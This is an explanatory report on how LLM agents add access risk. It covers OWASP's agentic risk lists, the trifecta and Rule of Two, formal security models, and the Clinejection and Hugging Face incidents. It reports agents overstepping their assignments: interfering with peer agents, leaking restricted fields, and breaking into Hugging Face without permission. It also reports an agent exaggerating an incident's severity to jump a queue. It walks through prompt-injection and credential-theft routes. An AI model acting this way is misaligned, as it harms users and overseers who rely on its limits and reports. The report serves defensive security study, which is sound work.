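OWASP also describes a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail, for which the developer has chosen an extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP gives a remedy for each root cause: an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only rights, or a requirement that the user review every draft and send it manually.

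The read-only remedies would stop the support assistant from answering customers, which is its job. Reviewing drafts would suit it better and could close both mail paths, provided the reviewer notices when a reply contains next year's prices or another customer's details. OWASP also mentions limiting how fast the assistant can send mail, but classes this as a way to reduce damage. A limit would do little to protect the price list, because an attacker needs to receive it only once.

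OWASP's usual test is whether the system needs a given function or permission for its intended purpose. SC Media similarly describes the 2026 entry as covering more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. The support assistant largely passes this test because it needs each of its tools to answer customers, so applying the test would leave the mail paths open.

### Identity and privilege abuse

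OWASP's list for agents, from OWASP (2025), appeared on 9 December 2025. Its leaders explain in a launch post that the project had already covered excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper. The post, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, matches some of the ten entries to incidents:

| Entry | What happens | Incident in the launch post |
|---|---|---|
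| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent someone else's goal | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have received | – |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a harmful tool, prompt or model while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
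| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted information misleads the agent in later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | – |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | – |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful on the agent's word | – |
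| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

The three leaders say these "are not theoretical risks", though the launch post lists incidents for only six of the ten. It lists none for identity and privilege abuse, but the post is only a summary, so this doesn't show that such abuse is rare.

Sotiropoulos (2026) writes in *Agentic Security* that identity and privilege abuse occurs when an agent inherits more authority than it should. Agents come across credentials in their prompts, memory and tool results, and can then reuse them in another task or pass them to another agent, although nobody intended this.

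In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for managing settings on GitHub, a site where developers store code. When the assistant hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges, it passes the token along too. An attacker then sends a crafted request to the coordinating agent, which uses the token to delete a private code repository or make it public. GitHub carries out the request because the token is genuine. The coordinating agent becomes a confused deputy, with authority it was never supposed to hold.

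PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, includes other patterns. A managing agent may pass all of its access to a worker agent that has only a narrow task, or an agent may keep login details from one session, which someone then misuses in a later one. An agent with little access may also relay a plausible instruction to a more privileged agent that trusts it. Snyk, another vendor, connects the entry to the "attribution gap" that arises when an agent has no identity of its own, which makes it hard to limit the agent to the rights it needs. The OpenID Foundation made much the same complaint to NIST about shared credentials.

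The support assistant has its own identity, and none of the three paths involves a leaked or stolen credential, but an employee outside billing still gets a record through the assistant's account. A company could address much of ASI03 by giving every agent a separate, well-governed identity and still leave the employee path open. PointGuard AI presents ASI03 as the agentic successor to excessive agency, but the older excessive agency entry describes this path better, with its example of a privileged account that opens everybody's files.

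### Least agency

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper recommended that every program and user have only the rights their job requires, a principle known as least privilege. OWASP's work on agents adds the principle of least agency. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, this means organisations should give agents only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks.

The invoice agent in OpenAI's guide shows why least privilege, the older principle, may not be enough. The agent needs the right to pay vendors, so least privilege would not have stopped it from trying to renew the subscription. Under least agency, the company would also limit what the agent may decide. The company could let the agent pay invoices that match an existing order and require it to refer any new commitment to a person.

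Likewise, the support company could have ordinary software choose which customer's record the assistant sees, based on who sent the email. The assistant would then only write the reply. If the software can establish the sender's identity, this closes the customer path, even though the service account's permissions stay the same.

Least agency includes no method for finding the minimum. Someone has to decide which tasks are safe and bounded, which raises the same difficulty as specifying delegated authority. Reducing autonomy also often means asking people to approve actions, and approval can fail. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists several such failures as threats. A reviewer might approve "Update customer record" without knowing that the agent will modify a live database directly. Or the system might carry out any request that nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker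 submits one on a Friday evening.

### Scoring frameworks against 193 threats

Researchers at an organisation called Crew Scaler used that list of threats to compare 16 security frameworks. To build the list, they started with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and had a generative AI model reason about how an attacker could exploit each component, which produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the researchers removed or revised any that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. They organised the results into 193 main items in nine categories.

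*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* then scores every framework against every item on a three-point scale, giving 3,088 scores. The work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first, with 65.3% coverage. The initiative has also published a threat taxonomy and a guide to threat modelling, so the list of ten might score differently alone.

Of the nine categories, data leakage is the closest to the three access paths. It averaged 1.340 across the 16 frameworks, and only non-determinism scored lower, at 1.231. The researchers had expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, an average of 1.340 means at most 34% of the data leakage scores were above the minimum.

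The researchers also state that no framework covers a majority of any category. This looks inconsistent with an overall coverage of 65.3%, because an average can't exceed the highest figure in it. They must be using a stricter standard for the categories, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The way they built the list also affects the results. They told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including threats in NIST's taxonomy. This avoids repetition, but it also removes many threats that the older documents handle well, so those documents were bound to score badly. The support assistant is a single agent, so the scores are little help in judging which framework would help the support company most.

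The method description identifies a reviewer for the threats but not who or what assigned the scores. This matters because scoring required judging whether each framework's guidance on each threat was specific enough, and two careful readers could easily disagree.

Even a perfect score would not measure how many attacks a framework prevents. A framework earns credit when its text addresses a threat, whether or not anyone follows the advice or the advice works. The scoring also counts every item equally, so the unanswered request on a Friday evening counts as much as a far more common attack. A company could adopt the highest-scoring framework and still leave all three access paths open, while a company that had read none of the 16 could close the employee path by making the assistant use the access rights of whoever is asking.

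Arora and Hastings evaluate their framework by matching its seven layers of controls to ATLAS's twelve tactics. Each tactic gets at least one layer. Privilege escalation, for example, gets the layers for user access and infrastructure. This shows only that the framework has a category of controls for each kind of threat, although Arora and Hastings take it as validation against an industry standard. To measure how well the controls prevent attacks, researchers would have to attack systems with and without them and compare the success rates.

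### Permitted actions in combination

Shen and colleagues criticise both OWASP lists for being too abstract and for not addressing how tools combine. They cite earlier research on "parasitic tool chains", in which an attacker links tools that are harmless individually. The agent takes in a malicious instruction from outside, collects sensitive data with legitimate tools, and then discloses it. The document path follows the same sequence, using the inbox, the document search and outgoing mail in turn.

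The criticism is slightly overstated. Sotiropoulos says the entry on tool misuse covers harmful sequences of legitimate tools that stay "in policy". In his example, an attacker's request leads an agent to treat valid records as old, delete them and email the affected data to an outsider, all with tools it is allowed to use. Shen and colleagues were also presenting a competing product, a platform that classifies threats to agents using 38 more specific patterns. But the general point holds, because an analyst can learn from OWASP's entry that such sequences exist, but not which ones exist in a particular company.

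More specific patterns would help an analyst recognise the document path, but no catalogue could contain the facts that make it possible at the support company. Anyone can write to the inbox, the service account can open the price list, and the assistant can send mail to any address. These are all ordinary features of a support system. An analyst has to consider them together, and know that the same model handles the email, the search results and the reply.

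Suppose a second company buys the same assistant with the same tools, but allows every employee to open customer records. The employee path then gives nobody new access, although every catalogue entry still applies. If this company also accepts support requests only through a form that its staff fill in, an outsider can't email the assistant directly, but their text might still reach it if an employee pastes it into the form.

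A team could also address every entry in a catalogue correctly and still leave an attack open. At the support company, it might install a filter against prompt injection, confirm that the assistant needs each of its tools, and check that the assistant has its own identity. An injection that got past the filter could still make the assistant send out the price list.

OWASP and others have worked to connect the catalogues to one another. OWASP's *Resources Library* has a table that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established standards, and Shen and colleagues' platform uses a fixed table to translate its 38 patterns into OWASP's categories. These tables help a team avoid treating one weakness with two names as two problems. But they only link entries to other entries or to controls, so they don't show the support company how its inbox connects to its price list. For that,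 the company needs a description of its own system that records whose text reaches the assistant, which rights each tool uses and where the results can go.

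## How can the access that an agent adds be represented and measured?

A company can describe its own agent with anything from a three-item checklist to a formal model that evaluates every action. The detailed models capture more of the access an agent adds, but they need information that is hard or impossible to get.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names the combination behind attacks such as EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. His example is a tool that connected agents to GitHub. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. He notes that vendors promptly fixed most such flaws in their own products, usually by blocking the route by which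 data could leave. No single vendor can do this when users combine tools from several suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the last condition. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
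- C: it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove property A by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, the developer can limit the bot to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent may also switch properties during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injected text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent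 could not send data out.

Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*, saying that it also covers changes of state, whereas the trifecta covers only data theft. Posting as simonw on the forum Hacker News, he then pointed out that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data.

Suppose an agent reads bug reports from the public and can delete duplicates. Someone files a report containing an instruction to delete all the others. The agent has no private data, so it doesn't meet the trifecta's conditions, and it has only two of Meta's properties. A team could classify the bug tracker as a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three. But most things worth changing are sensitive in that sense, so the rule would become a ban on combining A with C.

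Neither test covers an assistant that answers only employees but draws on records that some of them are not allowed to open. This assistant has only property B, yet it creates the employee path. Meta acknowledges that its rule is not enough to protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

Both tests are based on what an agent can do, and adding a filter that tries to catch injected text does not improve the result. A study described by Willison provides good evidence for this choice. Attacks adapted to 12 published defences got past all of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

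The tests are crude measures. Each produces a count from zero to three, and the count is the same whether an agent can read one customer's file or every customer's. The count also doesn't depend on whether anyone asked the agent to do what it does.

### One action in two contexts

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an agent's action can't be judged without knowing its context. In their example, an agent receives an instruction to delete a file with a certain ID. The deletion is legitimate if an authenticated user has asked the agent to clean up old files. If the same instruction comes from an outside source and the user's task doesn't call for deleting anything, it is an attack that destroys data. A filter based on the phrase "delete file" would either block both deletions or allow both.

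They define the execution context at step t as everything relevant to deciding whether an action is authorised:

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, and Tr_{t−1} is the agent's trajectory, the record of its earlier actions and what it observed after each. M_t is the agent's memory, which lasts across sessions, and E_t is the state of the systems around it. S_auth,t is the set of sources authenticated at time t. A source is anything that produces information, such as a user, a tool, a file, a website or the agent itself.

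The source permission graph, G, has an arrow from one source to another if the first may access or influence the second. For example, a user has an arrow to her own calendar but not to a colleague's. Siu and colleagues call this ordinary access control adapted to agents. The agent also has its own arrows.

An action is secure only if it has four properties, which they illustrate with a cooking assistant:

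| Property | Question | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the user's goal allowed, and do the agent's steps so far serve it? | Asked to order ingredients, the assistant starts shopping for a pan |
| Action alignment | Does this action serve the goal? | Asked to suggest recipes, it queries the user's medical records |
| Source authorization | Did the instructions come from authenticated sources? | Text on a recipe website makes it choose a particular payment card |
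| Data isolation | May information from this source go to this destination? | It tells one user another user's grocery budget |

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a case where the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's goal. The harmful version of the file deletion meets both conditions. A recipe that says to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's goal, so it isn't an injection.

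The graph can also be used to define a confused deputy, which is a case where the agent has an arrow to the resource but the user does not. In their example, a user without access to the personnel database asks for all employees' salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own rights.

An analyst can use this definition to measure what the agent adds for each person, by listing everything that the agent has an arrow to but the person does not. At the support company, the list for an employee outside billing contains only the customer records. This measure is closer to the working definition of AI-induced access risk than the others, which mostly describe everything an agent can reach, including what people could already reach.

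The model needs to represent memory separately because false memories can make the agent act on access that is not in the graph. Suppose a malicious document contains the false claim that Alice has temporary administrator rights to every database, and the agent stores it. When Alice later asks for data, the agent behaves as if the graph had an arrow giving her those rights. Her rights have not changed, so a database that checked them would still refuse the request.

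### Why the properties can only be approximated

To check the four properties, a defender would need five functions that Siu and colleagues call oracles. These are idealised functions that always give the right answer:

- Instruction attribution identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action.
- Source attribution traces each input to where it came from.
- The other three work out the goal behind a prompt, whether the trajectory serves that goal, and whether a single action does.

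Nobody can read these answers directly from a running agent. A language model processes all its input together, so finding the text that caused a tool call is an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Researchers can look at how much attention the model gave each part of its input, but this gives only a rough idea of the cause. Whether a passage caused an action may not have a yes-or-no answer, because passages can influence an action to different degrees. An agent could report which instruction it followed, but it might generate that explanation afterwards, without it reflecting the actual cause.

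Source attribution is difficult for a similar reason. If the model summarises five documents in one sentence, the defender has to track what each one contributed. Deciding whether an action serves a goal requires a judgement about meaning, which another language model can make, though perhaps not consistently when an attacker is trying to mislead it.

Siu and colleagues find some support for their analysis in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads while it works. A detector of injected prompts reduced the share of attacks that achieved their goal by 86%, and a filter that restricts the agent's tools reduced it by 88%. Marking outside text or repeating the user's prompt reduced it by at most 28%. They conclude that checking inputs or actions against the task helps most.

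This grouping is debatable because a detector of injected prompts sounds much like the input filters discussed under source authorization. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

The formula that combines the properties also has a problem. Its test for source authorization allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's goal, so that the agent can follow recipes. But the formula separately requires every action to serve that goal, so the source test excludes no additional actions.

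Siu and colleagues call the website's choice of payment card a violation, even though paying for the ingredients serves the goal. Their formula doesn't classify it as one, at least not through source authorization. One possible fix is to always require an authenticated source for certain choices, such as how to pay.

They don't claim that the four properties are complete. They reviewed 87 papers and found that every documented attack violates at least one of the properties, but a new attack might need a fifth. They also acknowledge that actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later make the repository public, and each step could serve the agent's task. Their framework covers one agent working for one user, so it doesn't specify what happens to authority when the agent hands part of the job to another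 agent.

### Blast radius along a chain of agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses this handover. A person starts a task and gives authority to an agent, which may pass some of it to a second agent, and so on. Each of them is a principal with a scope:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the principal may use, A is the set of action types it may take, and D is the set of data classes it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending external mail. When one principal delegates to another, software outside the model works out the new scope. The second principal gets only the resources, actions and data that both its role and the first principal's scope allow, and it inherits every prohibition.

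Each principal also has a budget. The organisation gives each resource r a number from 0 to 1, blast(r), for how much harm access to it could do. Using a resource consumes that much of the budget. The maximal blast radius of the i-th principal in the chain is:

BR_max(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p_i) − β_consumed(p_i) }

R(S(p_i)) is the set of resources in the principal's scope, β_max is its ceiling and β_consumed is what the chain has used so far. The blast radius therefore contains every resource that is in scope and that the remaining budget can cover. Muruaga's theorem says that it never grows along the chain:

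BR_max(p_i) ⊆ BR_max(p_{i−1})

Suppose a manager asks a coordinating agent for a sales summary. The coordinating agent reads the sales reports and delegates the rest of the work to a research agent. The company has rated the product catalogue 0.1, the sales reports 0.3, the customer records 0.6 and the payroll 0.9. These ratings and the budgets below are made up.

| Principal | Resources in scope | Ceiling | Consumed | Remaining | Maximal blast radius |
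|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | All four | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | All four |
| Coordinating agent | Catalogue, sales, customers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Catalogue, sales |
| Research agent | Sales, customers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Sales |

The coordinating agent loses access to the payroll because its role does not include it. It also loses access to the customer records because they would use 0.6 and it has only 0.5 left. The research agent's role includes the customer records, but it inherits the 0.3 that the chain has already used, so it does not have enough left for them either. An attacker who takes over the research agent through an injection can reach only the sales reports.

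The proof is that each delegation can only remove resources from the scope and reduce the remaining budget, so both sets in the definition shrink or stay the same.

The example also shows why the consumed budget has to carry over. If the research agent had started with none of its budget consumed, it would have had 0.7 available and could have opened the customer records. The coordinating agent could then have reached them by delegating, even though its own remaining budget was too small to open them directly.

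The guarantee also requires that scopes narrow at every step, ceilings never rise, and each resource has the same rating throughout the chain. Every action must pass through the software that enforces these conditions, and the attacker must not be able to reach that software.

Even then, the guarantee has three limits. The blast radius can stay the same at every step, so a company that gives all its agents the same broad scope can satisfy the theorem without gaining any protection. The set also contains everything a principal could open next, but doesn't show how much it could open in total. The manager's four resources, for example, add up to 1.9, almost twice the budget. Finally, the theorem covers only a single chain, so if the coordinating agent delegates to five research agents at once, their combined reach is limited only when they share one budget.

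Muruaga also proves that if every prohibited outcome needs at least one pair of actions on the list X, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. To test the system, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. In AgentDojo's four settings, enforcing the system reduced the success rate of attacks that send data out from 75–100% to zero.

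That result depends on whether the list is complete. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of them through. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of the attacks that cause direct harm succeeded, because each needs only one permitted action. The system also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed in AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions.

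Some agents, such as the support assistant that reads records and sends mail, have to combine a forbidden pair of actions to do their job. Muruaga's model lets the person who starts a session declare such a pair as part of the task, which removes it from the forbidden list for that session. The theorem then offers no protection against outcomes that depend on that pair. The model is most useful for chains of agents and less so for a single agent with a broad job.

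### What an agent can complete on its own

OpenAI's guide proposes three quantities for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that controls leave possible. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

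OpenAI and Muruaga use the term "blast radius" differently. Muruaga means a set of resources, which software can compute, while OpenAI means a judgement about harm. OpenAI's guide gives no formula for any of its quantities.

In one of the guide's examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose a company considers three designs:

| Design | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
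|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends its own replies | All cases, any address | Any case could go to anyone | It emails a customer's details to a stranger |
| A person approves each reply | All cases, any address after approval | Cases could still leak through a careless approval or another route | It reads a sensitive case and puts it in a draft |
| The agent also sees only the current case | One case, any address after approval | One case could leak | It puts details of the current case in a draft |

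Approval greatly reduces the maximum completed effect, but OpenAI points out that the agent will still have read sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route. For example, it may show a case to an employee who should not see it. The company using the agent therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

The maximum completed effect is probably the most useful of the three quantities, because a team must name the decision that would stop the agent in order to estimate it. It is also easy to underestimate. In the second design, it is small only if the person reads the drafts. If they approve everything, the design is hardly better than the first.

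### AI-induced lateral movement

Attackers who break into one system often use it to reach others, which security teams call lateral movement. They may follow network connections, or steal a login from one system and use it on another. Orca Security, a vendor, adds a third type that it calls AI-induced lateral movement, in which the attacker moves through an organisation's AI agents. For example, an intruder who can change only the labels on some servers might write instructions in a label and wait for a security engineer's AI assistant to read them.

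Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, argues that an attack through an agent differs from the older misuse of a login, in which the intruder obtains the login. Here the agent keeps the login, and the intruder influences what the agent does with it. He calls such an agent a trust bridge because it connects a place where anyone can write to a system that was never meant to take instructions from there.

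His main example is Clinejection, a case involving Cline, a company whose coding assistant developers install on their machines. Rizwan (2026) gives the company's own account in *Post-mortem*. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues filed on its public GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

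The agent could read the code and write to issues on GitHub, but it couldn't change the code or publish a release. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the automated process that published new versions overnight. An attacker could use an issue's title to make the agent run commands that planted altered files in the cache. The publishing process would later load those files, which could steal its publishing credentials.

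The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when the company replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on users' machines. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

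The harm was small, but whoever held the credential could have published something much worse. Rizwan writes that OpenClaw isn't malicious and that nobody accessed users' data. The Hacker News (2026) quotes an outside researcher, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who also considered the overall impact low.

It is not certain that the attacker got the credential through the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this route. It quotes Khan as saying that he had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. Schneider thinks it very likely that the attacker followed the steps Khan demonstrated, but notes that the public advisory doesn't establish this.

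The case also only partly fits Schneider's distinction. If the attacker did follow Khan's steps, they first moved through the agent without holding any credential. They then stole one and used it themselves, which is the older kind of lateral movement. After entering through the agent, they exploited conventional weaknesses. The case is more worrying in one respect, because an agent with very limited rights was enough to start the attack.

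A reviewer using any of the methods above could easily have missed it. The agent processed untrusted text and could change state, but it had no private data and no publishing credential, so a reviewer might have counted only two of Meta's properties. Muruaga's checks apply within a single session, but the issue sorting and the nightly release were separate runs. A team that had forgotten about the cache would have judged the maximum completed effect to be small.

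### What an adequate representation contains

These gaps suggest that a description of an agent's access has to include six elements. Leaving out any one of them can make a dangerous system look the same as a safe one.

| Element | What the analyst records | Clinejection |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of influence | Everyone whose text can reach the model, directly or through stored content | Anyone with a GitHub account |
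| Rights | What each tool's account may do, and what each person could do without the agent | Run commands, read code, write to issues |
| Delegation | Which agents and programs act on another's output, and with what authority | The release process used files that the agent could alter |
| Persistent memory | What outlasts a session, who can write to it and what reads it later | The shared cache |
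| Effects | What the agent can disclose or change, and whether anyone can undo it | A new version on users' machines |
| Independent boundaries | Checks that hold whatever the model does | None between the cache and the credentials |

An analyst can draw these elements as one graph and search it for access paths that cross no independent boundary. This search resembles the older analysis of how access rights leak. The analyst can then remove the agent from the graph, repeat the search, and compare the results to see which paths the agent added.

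None of the methods covers the whole graph. The trifecta and the Rule of Two leave out delegation and memory that outlasts a session. Siu and colleagues include memory and sources but cover only one agent. Muruaga covers delegation but treats all text as untrusted, and so does not record who wrote it. OpenAI's guide mentions all six elements but leaves each team to work out how they connect.

Like the rights-leakage analysis, the graph doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed. A team can estimate that from the attack success rate in tests, but should record the estimate separately from the paths in the graph, because a new model may resist injections better without removing any of them.

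After the incident, Cline removed the agent and stopped using the cache in any process that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived publishing tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific run of its own publishing process. Any one of these changes would have interrupted the route Khan demonstrated, but only removing the agent was specific to AI.

Boundaries are the element a team is most likely to record wrongly. Muruaga notes that an injection can override a prompt instruction to ask before deleting anything, so such an instruction is not a reliable boundary. An approval step that runs outside the model is better, provided the reviewer sees the action itself and not just the agent's summary, which an attacker may control.

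## How should a threat model treat an agent that oversteps its task without being attacked?

An access path usually begins with an outsider or an employee who has a motive. When an agent oversteps its task without being attacked, the path begins with the agent itself. The analyst must then decide whether to treat the agent as a possible insider threat, an unreliable component or a program with too many permissions, and each choice leads to different safeguards. Two experiments and several events from 2026 allow these three approaches to be compared.

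### Two agents with separate jobs

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies agents that are able to interfere with one another's work but have not been assigned to. It defines a violation as a state-changing action that the platform permits but the agent's instructions don't assign to it. A program counts violations by checking each logged action against a written record of who owns what, without trying to infer what the agent intended.

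The main experiment simulated a software release system. Two agents running the same model each had to get a release through a series of jobs by the twelfth round, using machines from a shared pool. Their role let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs. A simulation of optimal play showed that an agent could finish by round 9 or 10 without cancelling or restarting any of the other's jobs.

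Kanchi varied three things. One was the reward, which depended either on the agent's own score or on how far it was ahead of its peer. In the competitive version, an agent with score Sᵢ whose peer has score Sⱼ receives:

R = 50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / 2

A failing agent with a score of 0 receives 0 if its peer scores 100. If it cancels the peer's job, the peer's score also drops to 0 and the agent receives 50. Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of options included the action against the peer, and whether the agent was told the action's effect. The tool for interfering was available in every condition.

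Each of three models had 52 runs on each of eight combinations. The table shows how many of those 52 runs contained a violation. Its first row covers four combinations that had the same result.

| Reward | Action against the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
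| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Agents had the same permissions in the conditions with 0 violations as in the one with 52, so an analyst who recorded only what each agent could do would have rated all the conditions the same. Competition on its own had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5, but stating the effect of the action raised the violation rate for all three models.

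Kanchi concludes that the way an action is presented governs the behaviour. The experiment provides strong evidence for this, but the behaviour may not strictly require the action to be listed. GLM-5 returned no text for about 30% of its calls in two of the conditions where the action was not listed, so some of its zero counts may reflect missing responses. In a smaller test in another environment, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs when the action was not listed, although the paper's text says that no model did.

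The agents also may not have had a realistic alternative to interfering. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 runs, so Kanchi doesn't claim that agents gave up a workable legitimate route in order to interfere.

The smaller test used a queue of security incidents and ran six models ten times in each condition. When the action and its effect were listed, DeepSeek interfered in all ten runs, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 in nine, Mistral Large 3 in at least six and Qwen3-Coder in three. GPT-6 Astra never interfered, but both it and Qwen3-Coder returned no text on more than 90% of calls, so Astra's lack of interference is not evidence of restraint.

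Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs across the two environments, though Opus may have recognised that it was in a test. When the models explained themselves, they said interfering would be harmful or unfair about 88% of the time, and that the resource wasn't theirs about 28% of the time. A model that holds back because interfering seems harmful or unfair may still overstep when that looks helpful, as it did to the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription.

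### When software enforces the assignment

Kanchi then tested two defences in a revised version of the incident queue. Each agent had one incident to resolve before a deadline, and both could finish if they took turns with a shared slot. One defence was a fixed rule that refused any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller model that read each proposed action alongside the assignment record and allowed or refused it.

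Without a defence, GLM-5 interfered in 3 of 40 runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 27 and DeepSeek in 24. Both defences reduced this to zero. The fixed rule was bound to do so, since it refuses exactly what the detector counts as a violation. More informatively, both agents met their deadlines in all 40 runs under the fixed rule, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without it.

An agent could still delay its peer by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which moved it ahead in the queue. Neither defence could stop this because the agent was acting on its own resource. This happened in a few of the defended runs, and in one the peer missed its deadline.

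Kanchi argues that companies can't set permissions task by task because assignments may change every hour. But the fixed rule comes close to doing that, since it looks up the current assignment and blocks everything else. The rule works so well partly because the experiment's record of assignments is complete and unambiguous, as Kanchi acknowledges. A company would have to keep such a record up to date, and an assignment like "process the invoices" would be hard to express in it.

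The definition of a violation also leaves out reading. An agent that opened every customer record without changing any would not meet it, even if the agent told an unauthorized person what it had read.

### Restricted data that nobody requested

*EAIR* tests that kind of disclosure. An employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question that doesn't call for private data. The assistant cannot open the full record, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for human resources, finance or security. The specialist can see four fields that the employee isn't allowed to see. In one run, an employee asked about a project's budget. The finance specialist's answer included a vendor's sealed bid and the executive reserve, and the assistant passed it on to the employee.

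The researchers ran ten models nine times each, three times in each department. They deliberately chose a vulnerable configuration:

- The employee's identity and permissions did not travel with the question.
- The specialist's instructions told it to trust the assistant and give complete answers.
- The record system did not restrict individual fields.
- The restricted fields were relevant to the question.

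One safeguard still let the specialist send a question back, and the reply would include who the employee was and which fields they could see.

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs, or 78%. The rate for individual models ranged from one run in nine to all nine. The specialists withheld pay in all 30 human resources answers but disclosed performance ratings in 21 of them. They seem to have judged which fields were sensitive without checking what this employee was allowed to see.

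The specialists used the question channel in only six runs, always after opening the record, and never to ask about permissions. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because the channel's description said only that it sent a question to the delegating agent. A specialist had no particular reason to expect a reply about permissions.

Specialists disclosed restricted fields in 73 runs, and the assistant, which could have withheld the information, passed it on in 70 of them. A search of the answers for exact copies of the protected values would have caught only 32 of those 70, because agents often paraphrased.

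The researchers then changed the handoff so that software must attach the employee's identity, the record they are asking about and the fields they may see, and it rejects any request that lacks them. In 20 new runs, no restricted field reached the employee, though with so few runs the true leak rate could still be as high as 16%. The new runs used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the original ten models, so the earlier 78% rate and the new zero rate are not directly comparable.

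The repair also leaves part of the decision to the model. The software always gives the specialist the list of permitted fields, but the specialist can still open the whole record, and only its instructions limit it to the list. A record system that returned only the permitted fields would be a firmer boundary. The check on the assistant's continued usefulness was also lenient, since an answer passed if it contained one relevant keyword.

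### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had no permission to use the internet or, in these tests, to communicate with one another.

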